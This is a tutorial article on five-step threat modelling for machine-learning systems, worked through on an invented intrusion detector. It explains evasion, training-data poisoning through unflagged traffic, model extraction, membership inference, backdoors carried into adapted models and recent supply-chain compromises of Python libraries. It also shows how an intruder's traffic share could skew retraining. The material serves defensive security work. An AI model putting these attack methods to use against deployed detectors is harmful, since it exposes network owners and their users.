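# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems in five steps

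## What the five steps are, and the intrusion detector used as an example

Threat modelling is a structured exercise in which the people responsible for a system look at it as an attacker would, work out what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. Software engineers have practised it in an organised form since the late 1990s, mostly on ordinary programs and networks. Systems that contain a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from example data rather than written rules, need it just as much. They also add a difficulty, because an attacker who can influence the data may be able to change the system's behaviour without breaking into anything.

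A network intrusion detector, which monitors network traffic and flags what looks malicious, is a good example. Attackers have an obvious reason to study it, and they send some of the traffic it monitors.

### The exercise and the document it leaves

The main purpose of threat modelling is to find mistakes in a design while they are still cheap to fix. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* tells designers to shift their attention from how a product should work to how somebody might abuse it, and says that adding security during design costs much less than adding it afterwards. For an intrusion detector, this means asking who else can get traffic into the data it learns from, as well as whether it catches malicious traffic. Teams can also threat-model a system that is already running. This is harder, but the trade site DevX considers a late threat model much better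 than none.

Opinions differ on who should take part. Guidance from Tufts University recommends a group of people who know the system's architecture. DevX recommends including developers, network administrators, testers and ordinary users, with one person to run the sessions and compile the documents. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, allows for security experts working alone, experts working with engineers, or engineers working without experts. He supports the last arrangement because experts are scarce and because people who analyse their own system gain a sense of ownership and a better understanding of its security. If the system contains a trained model, the group also needs whoever collects and labels the training data, since a software architect may not know where the labels come from.

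The exercise produces a document, the threat model, which at its simplest is a list of possible threats. Ideally the list is sorted by risk, according to course notes from the University of Wisconsin. Potter (2016) wants every entry to follow one pattern: an actor does something to an asset, for some outcome, because of some motivation. An entry for an intrusion detector might read: "A criminal group disguises its traffic to get past the detector's classifier, so that it can copy customer records out of the network, because it can sell them." The pattern is useful because it rules out entries like "Hackers might fool the model", which leaves out what the hackers want and what the company stands to lose. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a chapter of guidance for application developers, the document also records what the team did about each known threat, even if it did nothing. Microsoft expects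 teams to begin the document early and keep revising it, since nobody finds every threat in a single pass.

In machine-learning papers, "threat model" usually means only the stated assumptions about the attacker, often a paragraph on what the attacker knows and can change. *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS* (Alatwi, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Newcastle University, uses the phrase both in this sense and for the full exercise ("NIDS" is short for network intrusion detection system). Its background chapter has an "adversarial threat model", which profiles an attacker by goals, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The next chapter has a full threat-modelling exercise, with a diagram of the system, a list of threats, and countermeasures. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues,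 2022) calls for attacks "based on realistic threat models", where the phrase again refers to assumptions about the attacker.

Security engineers also use "threat modelling" in two senses. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* contrasts the question "What's your threat model?", which is about eliciting requirements, with "Have you threat modeled that component?", which is about analysing a design. People at Microsoft almost always mean design analysis.

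The difference matters to anyone who reads the research for practical guidance. If a paper reports that an attack succeeds under a "white-box threat model", the researchers assumed that the attacker knows everything about the model. A reader would still need to find out whether any real attacker could know that much about a particular company's detector, and what the company would lose. "Adversary model" is a better name for the assumptions, and it is also the name of one of the five steps.

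### The five steps

Alatwi divides threat modelling into five steps, each of which identifies one element:

1. **Assets.** The team lists whatever would hurt the system's owner or users if somebody stole it, corrupted it or put it out of action, which gives an inventory of hardware, software, services and data worth protecting.
2. **Attack surface.** Going through the system part by part, the team produces a map of the points at which an adversary can put something in, take something out or observe it.
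3. **Adversary model.** This step yields a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do.
4. **Vulnerabilities and threats.** The team produces a list of weaknesses, matched with the harmful events that could follow if the adversary exploited them.
5. **Mitigations.** For each threat that matters, the team chooses measures that prevent it, detect it or reduce the harm.

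Alatwi defines the attack surface more narrowly than the definition above, as the points vulnerable to "unauthorized entry". Taken literally, that would miss much of a detector's attack surface, because a detector has to accept whatever traffic arrives and the sender needs no authorisation. When she applies the idea to a detector, however, she goes beyond this definition and includes the model's outputs.

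The five steps are older than most work on attacking trained models. Alatwi credits them to Myagmar, Lee and Yurcik's "Threat modeling as a basis for security requirements", a paper for a 2005 symposium on requirements engineering. None of them is specific to machine learning, so a security team can use the procedure it already knows and add the model, its training data and its outputs to the things it examines.

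Alatwi's exercise doesn't follow her list in order. She first worked on it with her supervisor, Charles Morisset, and their paper, *Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), reported 46 possible threats. In the thesis version, she starts with the components of a detector, derives the attack surface from them, draws how data flows between them, and then searches for threats with two standard tools, attack trees and the STRIDE checklist. She has no separate stage for assets. Perhaps for that reason, many of the impacts she assesses are harms to the model, such as lower accuracy, and readers must work out for themselves what the network's owner would lose.

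*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, which applies STRIDE to a healthcare system, criticises the 2022 paper more sharply. It says that this paper and two others lack a proper model of the system and don't show how attacks on the learning algorithm fit together with conventional cyberattacks. The first criticism seems too strong when applied to the thesis, which has a data flow diagram that includes the machine-learning components. The second is more justified, since Alatwi uses one tool to look for weaknesses of the algorithm and the other to look for other technical threats.

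Other schemes cut the same work differently. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, uses three steps: take the application apart, determine and rank the threats, then choose countermeasures. Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and later wrote a standard textbook on it, is known for four questions:

- What are we working on?
- What can go wrong?
- What are we going to do about it?
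- Did we do a good job?

MITRE's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) uses numbered questions of this kind as its framework, and puts both STRIDE and attack trees under "What Can Go Wrong". Assets and attack surface belong roughly to Shostack's first question, the adversary and the threats to his second, and mitigations to his third. The five steps have no counterpart to his fourth, which is a real gap because a team could do all five badly and have no step for finding out. However, none of the four questions covers who the attacker is. That omission can be serious for a trained model, since many attacks work only for somebody with particular knowledge or access. Shostack thinks there is no single correct way to do threat modelling, and a team that uses the five steps can add his fourth question at the end.

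### How a trained model works inside a detector

Most of the terms that the later steps need come from the way a model learns. A *feature* is a number computed from raw data, such as how long a connection lasted. A *label* is the correct answer attached to an example, here "malicious" or "harmless". *Training* is the process of adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. In symbols, for $n$ training examples with features $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error small:

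$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. *Inference* follows training. The parameters stay fixed, and the model takes new features and returns a prediction. A classifier often outputs a score, and its operators choose the threshold above which an item counts as malicious. If they lower the threshold, the detector catches more attacks and raises more false alarms.

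In Alatwi's version of the machine-learning pipeline, engineers define the problem, collect and clean data, choose a model, train it, evaluate it and deploy it. To evaluate the model, they hold back part of the data from training and test the model on it. This test is sound only if future traffic resembles past traffic, and an adversary has reason to make it different.

Some intrusion detectors don't contain a model. Signature-based detectors compare traffic with patterns of known attacks. They raise few false alarms but miss new attacks. Anomaly-based detectors compare traffic with a baseline of normal behaviour, often one built by a machine-learning algorithm. They can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms. A third kind tracks whether each connection follows the rules of its protocol.

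A detector with a trained model has four main parts in Alatwi's description:

- **Traffic capture.** A sniffer, a program that reads packets off the network, collects the traffic. It can work passively on a copy or sit in-line, in the path of the traffic. The system then groups packets into flows, where a flow is a summary record of one network connection, with such details as its duration, ports and byte counts.
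- **Pre-processing.** Software turns each flow into features, drops the ones that add little, converts categories such as the protocol into numbers, and rescales everything so that features with large values don't drown out the rest.
- **Detection.** The trained model classifies the flow.
- **Response.** The system acts on the result according to rules that its operators set in advance, for example by raising an alert or blocking the connection.

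Pre-processing determines what information reaches the model. One common way to rescale a feature is to subtract its smallest value in the training data and divide by its range. If the training flows lasted between 0 and 200 seconds (illustrative figures), a flow of 50 seconds becomes 0.25. A flow of 300 seconds becomes 1.5, which is outside the range of the training data, so the model's behaviour there is unpredictable.

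Four families of attack on trained models come up often. They match the four categories that *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) lists from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Membership inference here represents the category that the institute calls inference.

- In *evasion*, the attacker changes an input so that the trained model misclassifies it.
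- In *poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the training data or the training process so that the resulting model errs.
- In *model extraction*, the attacker sends the model many inputs and uses the outputs to work out its parameters or build a copy.
- In *membership inference*, the attacker uses the model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

In terms of the formula, evasion changes $x$ and leaves $\theta$ alone, while poisoning changes $\theta$, usually by way of the training examples. The other two leave the model as it is and take information out of it. (The word "inference" does double duty here: in the name of the attack it has its everyday meaning of drawing a conclusion.)

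### The example detector

The example is a fictional company that runs this kind of detector on its own network. All figures about it are illustrative.

| Property of the invented detector | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Machines on the network | 2,000 |
| Flows per day | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious flows per day | 100 |
| Share of malicious flows that the classifier catches | 95% |
| False-positive rate (share of harmless flows that it flags) | 0.01% |
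| Response to a flagged flow | The system blocks the connection |
| Alerts that analysts can review per day | 200 |
| Retraining | Weekly, on the last 30 days of flows |
| Label for flows that nobody flagged | Harmless, automatically |

On an ordinary day the classifier catches 95 of the 100 malicious flows and misses 5. It also flags 0.01% of the 999,900 harmless flows, which is about 100. The analysts therefore receive about 195 alerts, just within the 200 they can handle. About half of the alerts are false, because malicious flows make up only 0.01% of the traffic, the same percentage as the false-positive rate. By the time an analyst sees a false alarm, the system has already blocked somebody's legitimate connection.

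Plain accuracy would be a useless measure for this detector. It makes about 105 mistakes a day, 5 misses and 100 false alarms. A detector that never flagged anything would score slightly better because it would make only 100 mistakes, even though it would miss every intrusion.

Retraining introduces a different problem. Analysts label the flagged flows, but the company can't pay anyone to check the other 999,800 or so each day, so its software labels them all harmless. These include the 5 malicious flows that the detector misses each day. Over 30 days, about 150 malicious flows get the wrong label and 2,850 get the right one, if the analysts make no errors. Each mislabelled flow stays in the training window for four or five weekly rounds, so traffic that gets past the detector once is used as an example of harmless traffic for about a month.

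## Step one: listing the assets

For an ordinary program, most of the assets are the files and databases it uses. A trained model needs a wider search, because its behaviour also depends on old data, people's judgements about that data, and settings chosen months ago. A team can find these assets by following the system through its life cycle. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) divides this cycle into data management, model learning, tuning, deployment and maintenance, which includes retraining.

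That sequence should end with the model's retirement. The invented detector is retrained weekly on 30 days of flows, so two consecutive versions of its model share 23 days of training data. Last week's model file is probably a close substitute for the current one, so a thief who finds it on a forgotten server gains nearly as much as from stealing the live model.

For each asset, the team records an owner, a value and the property that must hold. The owner decides what happens to the asset and is responsible for it, but other people can often change it. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) defines access separately, as a function that gives each pair of asset and user a level such as none, read or write. In one of its examples, a user named John has write access to a file of training data, so he can change what the next model learns without changing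 the model directly.

An asset's value depends on the system. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* covers a small demonstration classifier that recognises pictures of huskies. It lists the stored model as one of six core assets but accepts the risk that somebody copies it, because the model would have been published if not for an upload limit. A copy of an intrusion detector's model is worth far more to a thief, who could use it to practise evading the detector in private.

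Four properties cover most assets:

- *Confidentiality*: only the right people can read it.
- *Integrity*: nobody has altered it without permission.
- *Availability*: it works when somebody needs it.
- *Authenticity*: it really comes from its supposed source.

Mauri and Damiani add non-repudiation (nobody can deny that the model produced a given output) and authorisation (only permitted parties can use the model). They also redefine the familiar properties for trained models. They consider a model available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise. A detector that flags flows at random is therefore unavailable, even if it runs without a fault on healthy servers.

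### What a trained model adds

The raw data comes first. For the detector, this means the captured flows, which also record who on the company's network talks to whom. Mauri and Damiani give an exact test for whether a model keeps such records confidential. Let $D$ be the training set, $e$ one record in it and $r$ a random record, and train a second model on

$$D' = (D \setminus \{e\}) \cup \{r\}$$

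Suppose one model is trained on a data set that includes an example $e$, and a second is trained on the same data without $e$. The training set is confidential if somebody who watches the first model can infer no more about $e$ than by watching the second. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fail this test outright. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new item the label of the most similar training example, so it has to carry its whole training set with it, and anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

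Labels need a separate entry from the flows because different people and programs produce them. The feature-extraction code and its rescaling constants also need their own entry. If somebody changes the stored range for connection length from, for example, 200 seconds to 2,000, the model receives every connection length at a tenth of its correct value and makes errors even though its weights are intact. The weights, the model's learned parameters, are the asset most people think of first. The alert threshold is easier to forget because it is one number in a settings file, but an intruder who raises it far enough can stop the detector from raising alerts.

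Outputs are assets because the company acts on them, so a forged "malicious" verdict cuts off a legitimate connection. Outputs also turn into feedback data, which the running system collects for its next round of training. The detector's feedback data consists of the analysts' verdicts on flagged flows and the automatic "harmless" label on everything else. The husky classifier doesn't learn from its users' pictures, so its author could mark poisoning through uploads as not applicable, but the company can't do the same for its detector.

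### From an asset's failures to its threats

STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani's method, uses Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to identify what could go wrong with each listed asset. Engineers first used this procedure in military projects and later in aerospace and manufacturing. The asset's owner first lists its functions. The team then notes what each function depends on, including functions of other assets, and identifies the defects that could impair it, with their causes and effects. Finally, security analysts match each failure to a security property, and through that property to one of the six STRIDE threats. For instance, a loss of integrity corresponds to tampering.

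The invented detector's labels make a good test of the method.

1. **Functions.** The labels tell the training algorithm which flows were malicious. Mauri and Damiani also want to know what an asset must *not* do, and these labels must not teach the model its own past mistakes.
2. **Prerequisites.** A correct "malicious" label requires that the detector flagged the flow and that an analyst had time to examine it. The labels therefore depend on the detector's outputs and on the analysts.
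3. **Failures.** Labelled data fails, according to Mauri and Damiani, when enough items go missing, enough spurious ones get in, or enough labels are flipped. The 5 missed flows that get a "harmless" label each day are already a small failure of this kind. The effect is that the next model may learn to tolerate that traffic, and an intruder stays unnoticed for longer.
4. **Threats.** Labelled data needs integrity and authenticity in their scheme, which gives tampering and spoofing.

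The third step reveals a problem that the fourth alone would miss. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as protection against changes by *unauthorised* parties, but nobody unauthorised touches these labels, because the company's own software writes the false ones. A team that went straight from "labels" to "tampering" might only put a password on the label database.

Mauri and Damiani's own case study has a similar problem. A solar-energy company sends sensor readings to an outside platform, where a model learns to predict hardware failures. Devices at the power stations sign the readings, so an attacker can't insert fake ones. However, the company adds the labels afterwards, and *STRIDE-AI*, the earlier conference version of the work, points out that the signatures don't stop anyone from flipping the labels. If the asset list had a single entry for "training data", the signatures would seem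 to protect the labels too.

The method depends on its table of properties, which needs checking. In the 2022 paper's general table, model parameters need confidentiality, availability and authorisation. In the conference paper's case study, parameters and hyper-parameters (settings fixed before training) need integrity and non-repudiation instead. The 2022 paper does require integrity for the "trained model", but that is a separate entry, so a team that looked up only "parameters" would overlook the threat of altered weights. It is safer to treat the table as a first draft and decide the properties for each asset afresh.

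### Lists by layer

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, sort assets by where they sit in the technology:

| Layer | Examples of assets | Typical weaknesses or threats |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Passwords and keys, datasets, models, source code, libraries | Theft, poisoning, evasion |
| Software | Prediction services, applications, virtual machines | Misconfiguration, exposed credentials |
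| Storage | Databases, files | Weak authentication, improper backups |
| System | Servers, computing clusters | Unpatched firmware, denial of service |
| Network | Firewalls, routers, switches | Misconfiguration, floods of traffic |

This list covers infrastructure better than STRIDE-AI's worked tables do. Its top row includes passwords and keys, and an infrastructure team will recognise the other four rows. It is much less detailed about learning, with a dataset listed as one item and no separate entries for labels, thresholds or feedback. The layers also make it easy to count an asset twice, since the detector's model is a data asset that sits in a storage asset on a system asset. Shostack, in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, warns against treating every element of a diagram as an asset, and reserves the word for things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to their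 owner. For the detector, the layered list works well as a final check for whether a whole layer is missing.

### What teams leave out

Foundjem and colleagues define an asset as a valuable resource that an organisation owns. The analysts' working day doesn't fit that definition well and is easy to leave off a list of files and machines. Mauri and Damiani have a category for "actors", but the assets they cover in detail are data, models and artefacts such as hardware designs.

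The invented detector depends heavily on its analysts. If $r$ is the false-positive rate, the daily number of alerts is

$$95 + 999{,}900 \times r$$

At the current false-positive rate of 0.01%, the detector raises about 195 alerts a day, and the analysts can review 200. At 0.1%, it would still be right about 99.9% of harmless flows, but it would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day. Together with the 95 true alerts, these would take the analysts nearly five and a half days to review. If they picked 200 alerts at random, they would see about 17 of the 95 true ones. The system would still block the other 78 connections, but nobody would look for the infected machines behind them. About 895 flagged flows a day would also have no verdict, so the company would have to guess their labels or leave them out of training.

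The analysts have little spare capacity even now. Six more false alarms a day would exceed it, and an adversary could cause them by sending harmless traffic that looks suspicious. The analysts' attention therefore belongs on the list of assets, with availability as the property to protect. The customer records and legitimate connections that the detector protects also belong there, though a team focused on the model can forget them.

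### Whether to start here at all

Some experts think that a team shouldn't begin with assets. Shostack (2014), in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, repeats a claim from his textbook that "There's no direct line from assets to threats". He argues that a finished list only tells a team what to look for in a model of its software, so the team might as well start by drawing that model. In his example of a retail bank, the obvious asset is money, which moves only in the general ledger. Yet almost every system at the bank, from the website to the programs that calculate tax, has some route to the ledger. A team that traces all the routes ends up with a diagram of the software, after also paying for the time of people who can explain the business processes.

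Shostack also has practical objections to listing assets. *The trouble with threat modeling* (Shostack, 2007) gives the example of a graphics library. A security expert might be able to name the assets it owns, but anyone else would get stuck. There is also no rule for when a list is complete, and Shostack + Friends Blog (2014) uses a $10 wheelbarrow as an example of something that may or may not belong on it.

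A more serious problem is that "asset" has three meanings. Shostack's *Assets, Again* distinguishes them: things the owner wants to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to either. A list of valuables can easily omit the stepping stones. After Russian hackers reached the US government through the software supplier SolarWinds, a news report raised concerns about nuclear secrets and vaccine data. *The Asset Trap*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, suggests instead that the target was the keys that mail servers use to sign email, because a thief could forge officials' messages with them. The post admits that this is a guess, but few people would have put those keys on an asset list. The detector's equivalent might be the account that its response software uses to block connections.

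The best-known reply came from Gunnar Peterson, in a review of the textbook that Shostack quotes. Peterson accepts a software-first approach for software companies. For banks, supply chains and healthcare companies, he finds that starting from accounts, confidential data and supplier access involves more of the organisation and makes it easier to connect threats with business harm. Shostack agrees about that connection, but in his experience assets come up when people discuss risk, after somebody has found a flaw in the software.

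STRIDE-AI weakens his first objection but doesn't remove it. Its four steps do lead from an asset to a threat, but in the solar-energy case the security expert first breaks down the system's architecture and picks out the assets from that, which is close to what Shostack recommends. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* combines both starting points by drawing the machine-learning assets into a data flow diagram. As for lists that never end, Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) limit the exercise to selected data in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

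Shostack says the best starting point depends on who is doing the work, and this seems right. People who build or run the detector should start from a diagram, because they know the software best. Managers who don't know how their systems fit together do better starting with assets, as does a company that bought its detector and can't inspect the code. A trained model strengthens the case for making at least a short asset list early, since a software diagram may show an arrow labelled "alerts" but not that the people receiving them can handle only 200 a day. Either way, the team should return to the list once the diagram exists and look for stepping stones.

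### The example's asset table

The owners and losses below are illustrative, like all the company's figures.

| Asset | Owner | What the company loses if it fails | Properties that must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records on the network | Head of customer services | Customers' trust, legal costs | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Legitimate connections | Network manager | Working time, sales | Availability |
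| Captured flows | Network manager | Sound training data, staff privacy | Confidentiality, integrity, authenticity |
| Analysts' verdicts | Lead analyst | The only labels that a person has checked | Integrity, authenticity |
| Automatic "harmless" labels | Data scientist | Detection of traffic that slipped through before | Integrity, including against the company's own errors |
| Held-out test data | Data scientist | Warning that a new model is worse | Integrity, confidentiality |
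| Feature-extraction code and rescaling constants | Software engineer | Correct inputs to the model | Integrity |
| Model weights, current and retired | Data scientist | Detection; secrecy about what gets past it | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Alert threshold | Lead analyst | The balance between misses and false alarms | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Scores, alerts and blocking orders | Lead analyst | Timely and correct responses | Integrity, authenticity, availability |
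| Account that can block connections | Network manager | Control over who can use the network | Confidentiality, authenticity |
| Analysts' attention (200 alerts a day) | Head of security | Investigation of real intrusions, reliable labels | Availability |

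## Step two: mapping the attack surface

The asset table lists what the company could lose. In the second step, the team looks for ways an adversary could get in and reach those assets, and ways data could get out. It can find most of them by drawing a diagram of the system and following the arrows.

### Data flow diagrams

A data flow diagram shows where data enters a system, which programs handle it, where it rests and where it leaves. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, use five symbols:

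- **External entity** (a rectangle): a person or system outside the software under study that supplies or receives data.
- **Process** (a circle): a running program or computation.
- **Data store** (two parallel lines): a file or database.
- **Data flow** (an arrow): data on its way from one element to another.
- **Trust boundary** (a dotted line): a border between parts that the team trusts to different degrees.

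The first four elements are standard in software design, and threat modellers added a fifth, the trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues call it perhaps the most subjective of the five because trust depends on the purpose, as when people trust a dentist to treat their teeth but not to repair their car.

The example is a fictional company whose salespeople send accounting files to a server for analysis. The first diagram shows the server writing to a database but doesn't show anyone reading from it. Readers belong in scope even though the customer never mentioned them, because anyone who can read the database can also leak it. The first diagram also shows the salespeople's computers in detail, as if they would always run the company's own program. The improved version reduces them to external entities, because an attacker can use any tool to send the server anything.

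Hernan and colleagues give four rules of thumb for catching errors in a diagram. Every data store needs a writer and a reader. Data can't get from a person's head to a disk without a process in between. Similar elements inside one trust boundary can be combined into a single element. A diagram should show the details on only one side of a trust boundary at a time.

### The example's diagram

The invented detector has four external entities, seven processes and three data stores:

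| Element | Kind | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers on the internet | External entity | Replies, or a dropped connection | Traffic |
| The company's 2,000 machines | External entity | Replies, or a dropped connection | Traffic |
| Analysts | External entity | Alerts | Verdicts, changes to the threshold |
| Suppliers of software and data | External entity | Download requests | Packages, datasets, updates |
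| Sensor | Process | Packets | Flow records |
| Pre-processing | Process | Flow records, rescaling constants | Features |
| Classifier | Process | Features, current model | Scores |
| Response software | Process | Scores, threshold | Alerts, blocking orders |
| Administration tool | Process | Changes to the threshold | New threshold |
| Labelling software | Process | Analysts' verdicts, list of unflagged flows | Labels |
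| Training | Process | Labelled flows, packages | New model |
| Flow store | Data store | Flow records, labels | 30 days of labelled flows |
| Model store | Data store | New models | Current model, rescaling constants |
| Settings file | Data store | New threshold | Threshold |

The administration tool is in the table because of the rule that a person can reach a disk only through a program. Without that rule, a first sketch would probably have an arrow straight from the lead analyst to the settings file, and nobody would ask who else can open the program that changes the threshold.

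The company's own machines count as external entities. An intruder who controls one laptop can make it send anything, so traffic from inside the network deserves no more trust than traffic from outside.

Trust boundaries separate the detector from the network, from the suppliers and from the analysts. The analysts need a boundary because their workstations are on the network that the detector monitors, and an intruder on one of them could submit false verdicts. Another boundary, inside the detector, separates the flow store, the labelling software and the training process from the model store and everything else that handles live traffic.

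*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* draws more boundaries than this in its healthcare system, including three for machine learning alone, around data engineering, model development and model operation. Labelled data crosses a boundary on its way to training, partly because different teams may handle labelling and training, and partly because attackers who want to poison a model are particularly interested in labels. In the invented company, one data scientist does both jobs, but the labels are just as attractive to an attacker.

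The healthcare study treats elements as trusted if they exchange data only with others inside the same boundary, and doesn't search them for threats, so the position of the boundaries matters a great deal. In the invented detector, this rule would exempt the labelled flows on their way to training and the pre-processing code, which exchanges data only with the sensor, the model store and the classifier. Yet attackers choose many of the numbers that this code handles, such as how long a connection lasts. A flow record crosses the boundary once, at the sensor, and its contents then reach the classifier and the flow store exactly as the sender shaped them.

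Hernan and colleagues are less strict and recommend spending less effort on flows inside a boundary, but not ignoring them. For a detector, the team should go further, tracing all data written by outsiders for as long as it stays in the system and including every element on its path in the attack surface.

### Reading the surface off the diagram

To identify the attack surface, the team asks whether someone on the far side of a boundary could write to, read or block each arrow that crosses it. The team then asks the same about each data store. A large diagram produces a long list, which a simpler picture of the system helps to organise.

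*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) treats the model as one stage in a data pipeline. Earlier work, according to the paper, considered learning algorithms in isolation. The system collects inputs from sensors or stored data, processes them digitally, runs the model on them, and passes the output to a person or another system that acts on it. In a self-driving car, a camera image becomes pixels, the model recognises a stop sign, and the car stops. An intrusion detector, the paper's other example, goes through the same stages. An adversary can try to manipulate the collection or processing of data, corrupt the model, or tamper with the outputs.

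Alatwi follows a detector's pipeline in the same way and finds four access points:

1. **Input collection and pre-processing.** Anyone who can send traffic past the sensor can influence what the model receives. Somebody inside the company could also alter the rescaling constants.
2. **The model.** An insider could replace the file in the model store. An outsider has a slower route through the flow store, because training turns stored flows into parameters.
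3. **Use of the outputs.** The adversary leaves the outputs alone and learns from them. Senders never see the invented detector's scores, but they can see whether their connection survives, which gives them one yes-or-no answer per attempt.
4. **Interference with the outputs.** The adversary deletes alerts, raises the threshold or forges a blocking order.

The separate entry for using the outputs helps because a team that looked only for tampering could overlook an adversary who changes nothing. In *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) point out that a model's predictions carry information about its training data, so the predictions can leak that data even if the company encrypts it.

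Training data is not listed separately among the four, but Papernot and colleagues treat its collection as a further attack surface. They are especially concerned about online learning, where the model updates as new data arrives and an adversary can shift it slowly by sending crafted inputs. They describe such attacks as common in spam detection and network intrusion detection. The invented detector learns weekly rather than continuously, but the traffic it monitors still becomes its training data.

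The attack surface is the same for every attacker. Papernot and colleagues compare an insider who can access a detector's model with an eavesdropper who has only recordings of network traffic. The insider is much stronger, but the system has the same points of contact in both cases. The team should therefore map all of them, including those that only an employee could reach.

### When attackers write the data

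Refusing odd input can protect most software, such as a web form that rejects anything that isn't a date, but it doesn't work well for trained models. Marchal and colleagues explain that people use machine learning where they can't write explicit rules for the data, so any check on the format is too loose to separate hostile inputs from harmless ones. An intrusion detector is an extreme case because it has to accept input from the people it should catch.

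Those people may also supply some of its training data. The invented company's 2,000 machines produce 1,000,000 flows a day, so an average machine produces 500. (These figures, and the others in this calculation, are illustrative.) Over 30 days, that machine contributes 15,000 of the 30 million flows in the training set, or 0.05%. If an intruder makes it send $k$ times its usual traffic while the other machines carry on as before, its share becomes

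$$\frac{500k}{1{,}000{,}000 + 500(k-1)}$$

At ten times its normal traffic, the machine sends 5,000 flows a day and supplies about 0.5% of the training set. Ten infected machines doing the same would supply about 4.8%. The intruder doesn't need access to the labels either, because the company's software marks every unflagged flow as harmless.

Reaching those shares takes 30 days of extra traffic. If the company retrains a week after the intrusion, a single machine's flows since then make up only about 0.12% of the training set. That gives the defenders some time, but an outsider may not need an intrusion. If the company hosts a public website on this network, anyone who opens 5,000 connections to it every day will also eventually supply about half a per cent of the training set.

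The team would need poisoning experiments to find out whether half a per cent is enough to change the model. However, the intruder's share of the whole training set can understate their influence on rare kinds of traffic. Suppose the network normally has 1,000 flows a day in some unusual protocol, and the intruder puts all 4,500 of the machine's extra flows into it. The intruder then supplies about 82% of the examples of that protocol, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would label such traffic mostly by the intruder's examples. The team should calculate the share for each important kind of traffic as well as for the total.

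### What comes from outside the company

Outsiders supply some parts of the company's detector. Marchal and colleagues call weaknesses in these parts *supply chain vulnerabilities*, and they argue that trained models make them harder to find. A programmer can look for flaws in an ordinary library by reading its code, but nobody can read a model's parameters in the same way, and tests can't cover every possible input.

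A detector can depend on outsiders in several ways:

- **Third-party datasets.** The invented company sees only about 100 malicious flows a day, so it might add a public collection of recorded attacks. It would then rely on strangers to have captured and labelled them honestly.
- **Pre-trained models.** To save money and data, many teams adapt a model that somebody else has trained. Marchal and colleagues cite attacks in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern switches on, carried over into the adapted model.
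- **Software libraries.** A tampered training library could plant a backdoor even if the data is clean. It could also hide training data inside the model for somebody to extract later. Training usually involves some randomness, so the company has no "correct" model to compare the result with. Libraries that pack models into files could alter the parameters on the way.
- **Shared threat feeds.** These are lists of suspicious addresses or files that organisations exchange. If the company used one to label its flows, anybody who could add entries to the feed could turn harmless traffic into examples of attacks.

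Alatwi lists supply-chain attacks among those that happen after deployment. Marchal and colleagues link tampered libraries to both training and inference, which seems more accurate, since a tampered library can do damage during training.

In April 2026 somebody published malicious releases of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Lightning AI's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the maintainers' advisory of 30 April, lists version 2.6.2 and everything later as affected and version 2.6.1 as safe. An updated copy of the advisory, dated 12 May and reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In pytorch-lightning* (2026), describes the added code as consistent with "a credential harvesting mechanism", which collects secrets such as passwords and access keys. It does not establish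 the root cause. According to *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026), an analysis by the security company Sonatype, version 2.6.3 appeared 13 minutes after 2.6.2 with the same malicious payload. The code could also use stolen keys to publish malicious versions of its victims' own projects.

This code was written to steal credentials, so the case is poor evidence for subtler attacks in which a library corrupts a model. Stolen credentials would still be a serious threat to the invented detector, because its training process needs access to both the flow store and the model store, and a thief with its keys could read or change either. The arrow from the suppliers to the training process on the diagram is therefore also a route to both stores.

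A month earlier, attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM executives Dholakia and Jaff (2026), reports that two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes on 24 March. A program that automatically installs the newest version could easily have picked one up in that time. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026) reproduces the company's statement, which traces the probable origin to Trivy, a tool LiteLLM used in its own security scanning. A team that maps its suppliers should therefore include the tools that build and check its software, even though they never run inside the finished detector.

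### Common mistakes

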